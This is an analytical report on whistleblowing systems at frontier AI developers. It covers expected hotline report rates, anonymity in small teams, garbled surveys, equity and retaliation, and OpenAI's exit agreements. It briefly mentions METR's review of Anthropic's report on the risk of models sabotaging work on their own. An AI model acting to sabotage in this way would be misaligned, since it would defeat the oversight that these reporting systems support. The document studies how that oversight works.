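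Early information also helps only if managers want it. According to Audit Analytics, employees of the listed company MiMedx told its officials in 2016 that it was accounting for sales illegally. The company denied the allegation and sued two of the employees, but a later internal investigation confirmed the misconduct. More reports might not make such a company safer.

### Companies and harms outside the sample

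Stubben and Welch studied only publicly traded companies, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have been in the sample. At Alphabet or Meta, a handful of reports about model safety would be too few to notice among those from the rest of the company.

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of 1.94 reports per 100 employees for private companies in 2025, against 1.19 for public ones, so private companies do not seem to receive fewer reports for their size. But nobody has shown that private companies with more reports have fewer lawsuits, which is hard to study because they disclose less about their legal troubles.

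The sample also contains few reports about the kinds of risk that worry AI safety researchers. "Workplace safety" in these records covers problems such as unguarded machinery and threats of violence. NAVEX now has a separate category for product quality and safety, which includes allegations that a product puts others at risk, but it made up only 0.69% of reports in 2025. Even in that category, many allegations are that a product fails to meet a known standard, so an investigator can check them in the same way as a noncompliance report.

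NAVEX's figures on how cases end provide little evidence about disputed technical judgments for a similar reason. Investigators at the median organization substantiated 44% of the allegations they decided, and across all organizations they substantiated 69% of those about product quality and safety. These rates could overstate the chance that a report about a disputed technical judgment will change something, because they exclude cases closed for lack of information, which may well be how many such reports would end.

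The median organization took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before. That is tolerable for a harassment complaint, but an AI developer could release a model before closing a case about it.

The most serious gap is that the outcome measures, fines and lawsuits, leave out dangers that break no law, harms that have not happened yet, and harms that nobody has traced to the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024 about AI risks that "weren't illegal yet". If one of them had persuaded a company to drop a dangerous plan, the benefit would not have shown up in counts of fines or lawsuits.

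California's SB 53 has since narrowed that gap, but lawsuits would still be a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A company with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe has a 97% chance of getting through three years without one, so its legal record would usually look the same as that of a company with no such risk.

For model safety, then, the study supports only the weak idea that managers can't fix what they haven't heard about.

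### How many reports to expect

Outsiders might still learn something from the number of reports an AI developer receives if they knew how many to expect. NAVEX collected data from 4,052 organizations, which had about 77 million employees and received 2.37 million reports in 2025. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest on record, but the middle 80% of organizations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6.

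At the median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 people a year, a company of 5,300, Anthropic's size in September 2026, would receive about 87 reports a year. A team of 30 would produce about one every two years.

An average of half a report a year still leaves many years with none. Suppose each of *n* people independently has a small chance *q* of filing a report in a given year. The expected number of reports is λ = *nq*, and the chance that nobody files is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *q* is very close to e<sup>−λ</sup>. The chance of no reports is 74% if λ is 0.3 and 5% if λ is 3.

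The figures below combine the median rate with each category's share of all reports and assume that every employee is equally likely to report.

| Kind of report | Share of all reports | Expected per year, company of 5,300 | Chance of none | Expected per year, team of 30 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 87 | almost 0% | 0.50 | 61% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.6% | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 97% |
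| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 0.60 | 55% | 0.003 | 99.7% |

Product safety is the reporting category closest to model safety. At ordinary rates, a company of this size would receive no product safety reports in 55% of years, and a typical team of 30 would file one about every 290 years. That rate is too low for a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, since its members see far more of the relevant problems than sales staff do. But even if that team filed all the company's product safety reports, it would still file none in most years.

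These are rough numbers, and there are several reasons why an AI developer's might differ:

- The median of 1.65 mixes organizations that log every concern, including emails and conversations, with those that log only the hotline and web form. The median is 2.36 for the first group and 1.06 for the second. A developer that counts only formal reports should use the lower figure, which gives about 56 a year for 5,300 people.
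- NAVEX includes only organizations with at least ten reports in the year. A company of 300 therefore appears only if it has more than three reports per 100 employees, which helps explain why the median for organizations with fewer than 2,500 staff is 3.27. For the larger size groups it is between about 0.9 and 1.4.
- Fast-growing companies use their systems less, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, and so do younger ones. Both descriptions fit Anthropic and OpenAI.
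- Retailers and health care providers are the largest groups in the database. People who joined an AI developer because they worry about AI may be much more likely to report a safety problem than a shop assistant is to report a faulty product.
- Reports cluster. One bad decision may prompt five people to write in the same week, followed by years of silence. For a given average, clustering makes years with no reports more common than the formula predicts.

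### Anthropic's answer to METR

One figure on the use of Anthropic's hotline comes from a review by METR, an outside evaluator. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the review, METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on, and Anthropic said that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

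The answer leaves out concerns about biological weapons or stolen model weights, and any concern that did not allege a breach of the RSP. It presumably also leaves out informal conversations, because Anthropic's policy does not treat those as reports. The review does not give the period covered or the number of noncompliance reports on other subjects.

METR does not describe any independent check of this answer. It tried to verify a separate checklist of Anthropic's technical claims by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, but interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. On another question, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, then corrected itself after looking further and finding that the pressure might not have been negligible. A count of formal reports is easier to get right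 than an assessment of training pressure, and there is no particular reason to doubt this one.

Even an accurate count of zero is very weak evidence. Anthropic was growing fast in 2025, but if it had 2,000 employees during the period in question, it would have received 33 reports a year at NAVEX's median rate, of which 0.23 would have concerned product safety. The chance of no product safety reports in a year would be 80%, and the chance of none about sabotage would be higher.

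The absence of product safety reports would be more surprising if staff at AI developers were unusually willing to report. If they reported at ten times the ordinary rate, Anthropic would receive an average of 2.3 product safety reports a year, and the chance of receiving none in a year would fall to 10%. But no one has measured how often staff report at any AI developer.

A year without reports is weak evidence that staff are afraid to report if few reports would be expected anyway. At one hypothetical company, staff report freely and make an average of 0.3 safety reports a year. At another, fear suppresses nine reports out of ten, which lowers the average to 0.03. The chance of a year without reports is 74% at the open company and 97% at the fearful one. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be either type, and then learned that it had received no reports that year, should raise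 the probability that it is the fearful type from 50% to only 57%. If the open company averaged three reports a year and fear still suppressed nine out of ten, a year without reports should raise that probability to 94%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, discusses sabotage at length, but its summary does not give the number of noncompliance reports. Neither does the summary of METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In December 2025, AIWI noted that if Anthropic published regular figures on the use and outcomes of its reporting system, it would be the first AI company to do so.

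### Concerns that never reach the hotline

The comparison of the two companies also leaves out the possibility that staff at a healthy company may have little use for the hotline. In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote in a public online discussion that, in reality, they would just post a concern about noncompliance with the RSP in a suitable channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The channel would usually be open to all staff, but it might be private if the concern involved work that only some staff could see. If the employee had no access to the private channel, they would message the team's leader. The employee said that colleagues occasionally raised minor concerns this way, and was very confident that the company would also welcome more serious ones.

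The employee then tried the formal route. They remembered that a shortcut to the reporting policy existed but not its name, so they had to search for it. They added alternative names for the shortcut so that others could find it more easily, and clicked through as far as the empty form.

If most Anthropic staff behave like this employee, they could have argued vigorously about sabotage risks, and the company could still have truthfully said that it received no formal reports. On Slack, people who understand a test can reply within minutes. Other companies' records also suggest that much reporting happens outside the hotline. NAVEX found that 41% of the reports that organizations logged in 2025 came through neither the phone line nor the web form. Investigators substantiated these at a median rate of 60%, compared with 39% for web reports and 33% for phone reports.

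But this is one person's account, and someone who defends an employer's culture in public is probably more comfortable with it than most. An employee who was afraid of a manager would not post a concern on Slack under their own name, and would be unlikely to join an online discussion about it either. The account also dates from when Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 staff. Posting openly may feel riskier in a company more than five times that size, where the author knows few of the readers.

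A company may therefore receive no formal reports because staff settle their concerns openly. It could equally receive none because staff fear retaliation, expect reporting to achieve nothing, or cannot find the form, or because secrecy stopped anyone from noticing a problem. METR made a related point about the models, recommending that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents so that its statements about not finding any would be more convincing.

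A company could count the concerns staff raise by every route, including Slack, and survey employees on whether they had ever kept a serious concern to themselves. If many had, a low count would suggest fear or a belief that speaking up is futile. An empty hotline would not be worrying if almost none had and staff often raised objections on Slack.

Anthropic could also publish a simpler number, the total of all hotline reports. About nine in ten organizations in NAVEX's data receive more than 0.3 reports per 100 employees a year, and even at that rate a company of 5,300 would receive 16. A total of one or two would be strong evidence that staff either distrust the system or do not know about it. If the total were 60, it would show that staff use the hotline for ordinary misconduct, but people who report a bullying manager might still hesitate to report a safety test that only six of them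 had seen.

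## Studies of anonymity where few people could have made the report

A hotline vendor can hide a reporter's name and device from the company, but it has to pass on the report, and the facts in it may identify the reporter. The Anthropic employee who tried out the form in 2024 conceded that when only one person could have made a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

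### How suspicion falls

Suppose eight people at an AI developer know that a safety test went wrong, and two of them have already voiced doubts about it in a meeting. Someone then reports the test anonymously. Their manager remembers the meeting and thinks each doubter is five times as likely to report as each of the others. If each doubter counts as 5 and each of the other six as 1, the total is 16. Each doubter therefore has a 31% (5/16) chance of being the reporter, and each of the others has a 6% (1/16) chance. If the manager knew nothing about the meeting, the chance would be 12.5% for each of the eight.

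The two people most likely to report are therefore also the most likely to be suspected. If one of the other six reports, suspicion will fall mainly on those two, even though neither made the report. Someone who foresees this may stay silent to protect them.

Cases where few people could have made the report are probably common, because people who use an official channel have usually raised the concern informally first. An engineer who has argued on Slack about a test has little hope of staying anonymous when later reporting it.

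### Why a responsive company may hear nothing

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) uses an economic model to study how the threat of punishment affects what employees report. In the model, an executive wants to stop misconduct, a manager may be misbehaving, and an employee can see what the manager does. The manager threatens to punish the employee if the executive intervenes.

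Suppose the executive intervenes whenever the employee reports, and never otherwise. The manager then knows from any intervention that the employee reported. The manager loses almost nothing by threatening retaliation, because the threat only has to be carried out after a report, and a frightened employee never makes one. Employees stay silent whether their manager is honest or dishonest, so the executive can't tell from silence which kind of manager they have.

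The solution is for the executive to respond less predictably, for example by sometimes intervening without a report. The manager then cannot tell from an intervention whether the employee spoke up. Employees who keep quiet may also face punishment, so they have less reason to keep quiet.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find a related problem when there are several possible accusers. If the penalty for conviction is very severe, a manager who has abused one person has more reason not to abuse others. A victim therefore has reason to think that nobody else has anything to report, but each victim is more willing to report if others will. People then base their reports heavily on guesses about one another, and in the extreme the reports convey almost nothing about whether the abuse happened. One proposed remedy is a milder penalty.

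Only part of this argument applies to the eight engineers. They all know about the same faulty test, so none has to wonder whether the others have seen a problem. But each may still wait for someone else to report first, especially if the company considers one report too little to act on.

### The arithmetic of a garbled survey

A company can also add noise to a survey. In a garbled survey, software randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the employee reported anything. In an older method, respondents add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die in private and answering "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth is. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, explain that frightened people often ignore the die and answer "no". Once everyone does that, a "yes" again exposes the person who gave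 it. If software adds the noise, some recorded answers will be "yes" even when every employee is too scared to complain.

Let *q* be the share of people who would truly report a problem, and *g* the chance that the software turns a "no" into a "yes". The recorded share of "yes" answers is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*g*

If *q* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Out of 100 people, 10 answer "yes", and the software records a "yes" for about 18 of the other 90. About 10 of the 28 recorded "yes" answers, or 36%, are therefore genuine.

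| Would truly report (*q*) | "No" recorded as "yes" (*g*) | Recorded "yes" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 2% | 20% | 22% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 92% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 67% |

The protection is strongest when few people are willing to report. At a garbling rate of 20%, if only 2% of people actually answer "yes", a manager who punishes someone for a recorded "yes" will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

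A worker might value making a complaint at 15 and stand to lose 100 if the manager were certain who had complained, or proportionately less if the manager were less sure. The worker also sees a 40% chance that the manager will obtain the recorded answers. Under direct questioning, the expected loss is 40, so the worker doesn't complain. If a recorded "yes" is only 36% likely to be genuine, the expected loss falls to about 14, and the worker complains. Answering "no" isn't completely safe either, because the software may change it to "yes".

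The company can't tell which answers are genuine, but it knows *g*, so it can work backwards from the recorded share to *q*:

*q* = (recorded share − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

This estimate is more precise when more people answer. With the numbers above, its standard error is about 0.025 for 500 people, so the company could be fairly confident that between 5% and 15% of them had a problem to report. For eight people, the standard error is about 0.2, twice the share the company wants to measure.

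In a team of eight with no concerns, the chance of exactly two recorded "yes" answers is 29%. If one of the eight has a concern, the chance is 37%. A director who sees two therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone has a concern. Only a count of zero would be conclusive, because the software never changes a "yes" to a "no".

The method therefore protects people in small teams very well, but a company can learn little from it about any one team. Surveying more people does not help if only one team has seen the problem. Suppose the eight engineers who know about the faulty test are among 500 staff who take the survey, and all eight answer "yes". They are 1.6% of the total, and the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the company could not distinguish their answers from noise. A developer could use a garbled survey to learn that many of its researchers feel pressure to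 approve tests, but the survey would probably miss a flaw that only one team knows about.

Fixing the number of false answers in advance makes the estimate more precise. The software could record a "yes" for exactly two people in every ten, whatever they answer. A team of ten with no complaints would then always have two recorded. If three were recorded, at least one complaint would be genuine, and a manager who saw the figures could punish all three people. Boudreau and colleagues used roughly this design and acknowledge that it gives workers less protection if the data leak. A team of eight at an AI developer would be safer if the software randomized each person's answer independently.

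### Harassment in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that had more than 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. The trial ran from September to November 2021, according to its registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from 112 production teams at two plants, outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

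The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to a garbled survey that turned 20% of "no" answers into "yes". They also randomized whether interviewers spent time building rapport and whether interviewers asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

| Type of harassment | "Yes" in the standard direct survey | Increase from garbling | Estimated share in all garbled surveys | Share the company's own channels would have caught |
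|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 7.7% | 1.9% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The columns don't add up exactly because the increases come from a regression that compares all versions of the survey.

The estimates in the last column are based on what workers in the direct surveys told interviewers about their use of the factory's internal channels. Those channels would have caught little more than a quarter of the threats that the garbled survey found, and about a sixth of the physical harassment. The difference between the direct and garbled surveys is better evidence of fear than a low count of hotline reports, because the researchers changed only how they asked and assigned workers to each version at random.

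The average production team had 53 workers, but probably far fewer could plausibly have made a given complaint. A supervisor who has hit someone, for example, knows who might complain about it. The factories resemble the AI developer with eight informed engineers in this respect, but garbling still increased reporting at the factories.

Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had no significant effect on reporting. This is the experiment's most direct evidence on whether removing identifying details encourages people to report, but it is imprecise. For sexual harassment, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.4. The interviewers also called workers on numbers supplied by the company's personnel department, so workers had good reason to think that someone could identify them anyway. Still, the result fits the idea that removing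 identifying details does little for people whom the facts of the report already identify.

Building rapport had no clear effect either. The measures may work better together. Workers who got all three (garbling, rapport building and no identifying questions) reported more threats than the separate effects would predict, but the results for physical and sexual harassment were too imprecise to confirm this.

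The researchers also used the garbled answers to estimate how many victims each team had. Among the roughly seven people per team who gave usable answers, at least one reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%. Where there was one victim, there was a second in only 17% of teams for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. The researchers conclude that a company that waits for a second complaint will miss most cases.

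That conclusion is sound for a company that hears from only a few people in each team, but it overstates how isolated the victims were. If 13.5% of a full team of 53 had received threats, the team would have had about seven victims. The survey found few pairs partly because it covered so few people in each team.

### Whether deniability caused the increase

Workers who got the garbled survey also heard more reassurance. They heard that the system was set up to make it safe to report an issue, and that only the interviewer could ever know their answer. Perhaps they responded to this reassurance and ignored the statistical protection from garbling.

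Two checks make this less likely. After the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just heard the garbling script were no more likely to answer "yes", although they should have been if the script had made them more trusting in general. About 91% also correctly answered both questions testing whether they understood the method. When the researchers counted everyone who made a mistake as a "no", the effects shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant. The researchers still accept that they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

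Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues have since planned a better test. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025) describes a trial with 5,377 workers that compares direct questions with garbling rates of 20% and 1%, using reassurances that are as similar as possible. A rate of 1% gives much less protection, so if workers report just as freely, they may care more about having some deniability than about how much. The survey also asks about fatal accidents at the factory, and the researchers can check the answers against newspaper reports to see whether garbling produces false claims. The trial's registry entry, Boudreau's *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2026), was last updated in January and contains no results.

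According to the same plan, the main effect appeared again in a separate survey of garment workers and in a pilot. The effect therefore seems fairly robust among Bangladeshi garment workers, but its size is much less certain elsewhere. It varied even within the two original factories, where garbling raised reports of threats by 12 percentage points among men and by less than 3 among women.

A long-running system could also provoke reactions that a single survey does not. In slides with the same title as their paper, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) warn that managers may threaten harsher punishment to make up for being less sure whom to punish, and that workers may start accusing managers who have done nothing wrong. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which garbling produced better information than direct questions,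 but false accusations caused a small, persistent bias. The die-rolling method also worked better than theory had predicted.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest introducing such a system in two stages. The company first takes only mild action on reports and adds noise until people are willing to complain. It then gradually takes stronger action while keeping a recorded complaint as informative as before.

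### How recipients treat anonymous reports

Anonymity can also make a report less persuasive. In Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations*, heads of internal audit rated anonymous reports as significantly less credible than reports from named sources.

The study also varied what the reports alleged. In some, the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which reflected badly on the audit executive. In others, the wrongdoer had found a way around the controls. The executives found the first kind of allegation less credible but assigned more resources to investigating it. Handlers may therefore take a report seriously even if they doubt it. These were judgments in a study and do not show how real cases ended.

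Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decisions that people may question in safety reports. Like the audit executives, the officer could doubt a report that a test was poor but still investigate it carefully.

In the simple model of reporting, anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation, but it also makes the recipient more doubtful, which lowers the chance that the report changes anything. Suppose an engineer considering a signed report sees a 30% chance of a change with a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of retaliation with a harm of 200. The expected benefit is 30 and the expected harm is 40, so the engineer keeps quiet. In a large workforce, anonymity might cut the chance of retaliation to 5% and the chance of a change to 20%. The expected benefit would then be 20 and the expected harm 10, so the engineer would report. Among eight people, anonymity might reduce credibility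 just as much but cut the chance of retaliation only to 15%. The expected benefit would again be 20, but the expected harm would be 30, so the engineer would still keep quiet.

Anonymity probably damages a report's credibility most when the report concerns a disputed technical judgment. The handler wants to know whether the author is an expert on that kind of test or has misunderstood it, but the technical detail that would prove the author's expertise may also reveal who they are.

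### Adapting these methods to expert staff

For a small team, the most promising idea is to add the noise to the company's actions rather than to people's answers. An AI developer could re-examine the safety tests for a random selection of its releases. Suppose 10% of releases prompt a report, and the company investigates all of those and a random 20% of the rest. It would investigate 28% of its releases, and only 36% of the investigations would follow a report. A manager who saw an investigator arrive would have much less reason to look for an informer among the eight engineers. The investigator would still have the full text of any report, which a yes-or-no survey cannot provide.

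Random checks would protect a reporter only if they looked the same as investigations prompted by a report. An investigator who went straight to the one faulty test would give the reporter away, so every investigation would need to cover the same tests. Random checks also cannot hide the reporter from a handler who reads the report and knows the people involved. None of the experiments described here tested such checks, but the checks would be useful even if they encouraged no one to report, because some would find faulty tests without a report.

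A company could also use an escrow, a system that holds a report until a second person makes a matching one. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrows would help isolated victims of harassment. Escrows might work better for people who have all seen the same test result. If each of the other seven engineers independently had a 20% chance of reporting, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them would join the first reporter. But fear of the same manager could easily silence all seven, and waiting for a second report could be dangerous if the model is about to be released.

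Researchers at an AI company would understand a garbled survey more easily than garment workers who averaged under seven years of schooling. They would also know that software can secretly store the original answers, so they might trust only a survey run by an independent organization, such as the university institute that did the interviewing in Bangladesh. None of the published experiments covered here involved staff with this much technical knowledge, so it is uncertain whether that knowledge would make garbling more or less effective.

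Interpreting a "yes" is a harder problem. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers do not invent harassment, which is reasonable given the stigma of reporting it. An AI developer could ask an equally factual question, such as whether the respondent knows of a required test that the company skipped. But if it asked whether its tests were adequate, honest respondents would give different answers because they disagree. A garbled survey could show the board that 30% of the company's researchers distrust the tests, without anyone having to fear being identified. The board would need another way to find out whether those researchers were right.

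## Studies of stock, pay and the cost of losing a job

Anonymity can make retaliation less likely, but it doesn't reduce what a person loses if retaliation happens. For many people at frontier AI developers, that loss would be mainly company stock. Nobody has measured how stock affects reporting at these companies, so the evidence comes from studies of accounting fraud and workplace safety.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

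A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is valuable only if the share price rises above that price. Employees who hold options and know their company is inflating its profits have a reason to keep quiet, because exposure would probably lower the share price.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs of this among ordinary staff. According to Posner (2016), the study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreported accounts at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. It compared these companies with all those in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

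| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, from the start of the violation to its discovery | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44% |

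Misreporting companies granted about 15% more options during the violation than before it. Those without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one. Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, worth 6.14% of the company's stock, compared with 3.47% at companies with one.

Comparing a company with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its industry, but the link with whistleblowing comes from comparing different companies. Companies that grant many options may be younger or faster growing, or their misconduct may have been harder for staff to see. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues also described it as circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees stayed silent.

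Options may also draw staff into the misconduct, which would make them less likely to report it. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies manipulated their earnings more, mainly by changing real business decisions rather than accounting estimates. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link. An AI researcher who had helped approve a weak safety test might also be less likely to report it.

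Two features of the options study limit what it can predict for a hotline. It counted whistleblowing to regulators or the press, not internal reports. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson point out in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* that the study also could not examine when the options vested. It therefore cannot separate employees' fear of a fall in the share price from the additional fear of dismissal among those whose options have not vested.

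### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in state unemployment benefits to study the cost of retaliation. Companies choose how many options to grant but do not set these benefits, so when benefits rise, dismissal costs a worker less even if nothing about the employer has changed.

After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints concerned real hazards. The average complaint could still have become weaker, since more inspections tend to turn up more violations.

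This design avoids the main weakness of the research on hotline records, where good management could explain both the many reports and the few lawsuits. The effect was also concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely, whereas a statewide safety campaign would probably have raised complaints at well-run companies too. But a state that raises benefits may strengthen other worker protections at the same time, and those would also matter most where retaliation is common.

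Legal protection from dismissal seems to have reduced harm to workers. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. They attribute 14% of the decline in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994 to these rules. Some of this effect may have come from compensation claims, which make injuries more expensive for employers even if nobody reports a hazard.

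These effects should run in the same direction at an AI developer, but their measured size is a poor guide to how large they would be there. State benefits replace a few hundred dollars a week, usually for about half a year. Even the long-term loss of income from whistleblowing can be small next to an AI engineer's stock. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the government. Citing this research, *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) reports that companies fired more than a third of these people and that their average loss of income was about $8,600 a year, which would come to $86,000 over ten years.

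Other whistleblowers have fared much worse. In a British study that Bigus and Momsen also describe, 63% of 92 whistleblowers were dismissed, and those dismissed were out of work for three and a half years on average. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part in that study, while the American figures cover only people who went to court.

### Equity at OpenAI and Anthropic

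OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). This figure covers one year's stock pay, not employees' total holdings, and a few very large awards could raise the average well above what most staff receive.

When Anthropic listed, holdings averaged about $47 million per employee. But according to an outside estimate, at most about half the staff held more than $10 million, which suggests that the typical employee held about $10 million or less.

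At most start-ups, stock vests over four years, but none vests in the first year, a wait known as a cliff. Walker reports in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI has dropped its cliff. With a cliff, an engineer with a $6 million grant who was fired after 11 months would keep none of it. If the grant vested monthly from the start, the engineer would keep about $1.4 million and lose about $4.6 million. The change therefore helps new staff who are fired, but most of the grant is still at risk.

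Staff at a private company also need a way to turn vested stock into cash. One way is a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from employees. In December 2024, Goldman (2024) reported in *Fortune* that about 400 current and former OpenAI employees were set to sell stock to the investment company SoftBank at $210 a share. A much larger OpenAI sale closed in October 2025. According to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), more than 600 people sold an average of up to $11 million each, and about 75 reached the $30 million limit. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026.

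Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over these sales gives a company leverage over its employees, because vested stock is of little immediate use to employees who can't sell it. Anthropic should largely lose this leverage once the remaining limits on staff sales end, since employees will then be able to sell on the stock market without the company's help. OpenAI still has it. The company filed confidentially for a listing on June 8, 2026, but had not committed to a date, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026).

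### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the terms would have barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

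Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology. The law firm KKC, in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, writes that some of its anonymous clients also turned down their vested equity so that they could speak freely, while others broke agreements they did not know were illegal. It is much harder to learn how many people signed and kept quiet, because the agreements discouraged them from saying so.

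OpenAI quickly apologized after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. In July, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. In October, it published its policy on raising concerns, which led Transformer to question how much of the policy was public relations.

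OpenAI's promise did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that any other frontier developer could still propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit alone could keep someone quiet. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent contracts from waiving the rights it creates, but it was still a bill in August 2026.

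The bill might not fully protect equity either. It would give a worker who suffered retaliation their job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) warns that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and asks Congress to name equity explicitly. An engineer with a salary of $400,000 who spent a year out of work and lost $2 million in stock could receive $800,000 in double back pay and still be worse off. Sayidali and colleagues add that a court might consider the value of a private company's stock too speculative to award. That argument should be weaker for Anthropic now that its shares have a market price.

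Kokotajlo's case is good evidence that a company can use equity to discourage public criticism, and that some people will speak anyway. It is much weaker evidence about internal reports, because the agreements applied to people who were leaving.

### The expected cost of a report

An engineer who has $2 million in unvested equity and sees a 10% chance of losing it by reporting faces an expected cost of $200,000. Kokotajlo had a similar amount at stake, but the exit terms tied the loss directly to his refusal to sign. Someone who expected the company to enforce those terms would have put the cost of refusing at close to the full $2 million.

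The engineer's figure could easily be too high or too low. If a rival developer would replace $1.5 million of the lost stock with its own, the net loss is $500,000 and the expected cost falls to $50,000. If the engineer expects the share price to double before the stock vests, the expected cost rises to $400,000.

Unvested equity can also make people delay a report. If the $2 million vests evenly over two years, an engineer who waits a year halves the expected cost of reporting to $100,000. By then the company may have released the model, and it may also have given the engineer a new grant that puts as much money at risk as before.

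### Whether owners gain from speaking up

Employees who own stock also have a reason to report, because a hidden problem could destroy the value of their shares. Scheetz and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with 211 participants. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report a fraud than those whose options were worthless. The researchers suggest that people with valuable options wanted to stop the damage before those options lost their value.

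But the pattern reversed when vesting was far off, and people with worthless options were more willing to report than people with valuable ones. An AI engineer with years left to vest and stock that has risen in value therefore resembles one of the less willing groups. However, the participants were only stating what they would do. Half of the employees who held options also said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud, which suggests that owners have another way to protect themselves.

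A rough example shows when owning stock should encourage an engineer to report a flaw in a model. The engineer holds $10 million in company stock, $2 million of it unvested. The flaw has a 5% chance of halving the share price, and a report has a 30% chance of getting it fixed. Reporting is therefore worth an expected $75,000 to the engineer ($10 million × 50% × 5% × 30%). If the fix would delay a product and lower the share price by 1%, the expected loss is $30,000 ($10 million × 1% × 30%), which leaves a net gain of $45,000.

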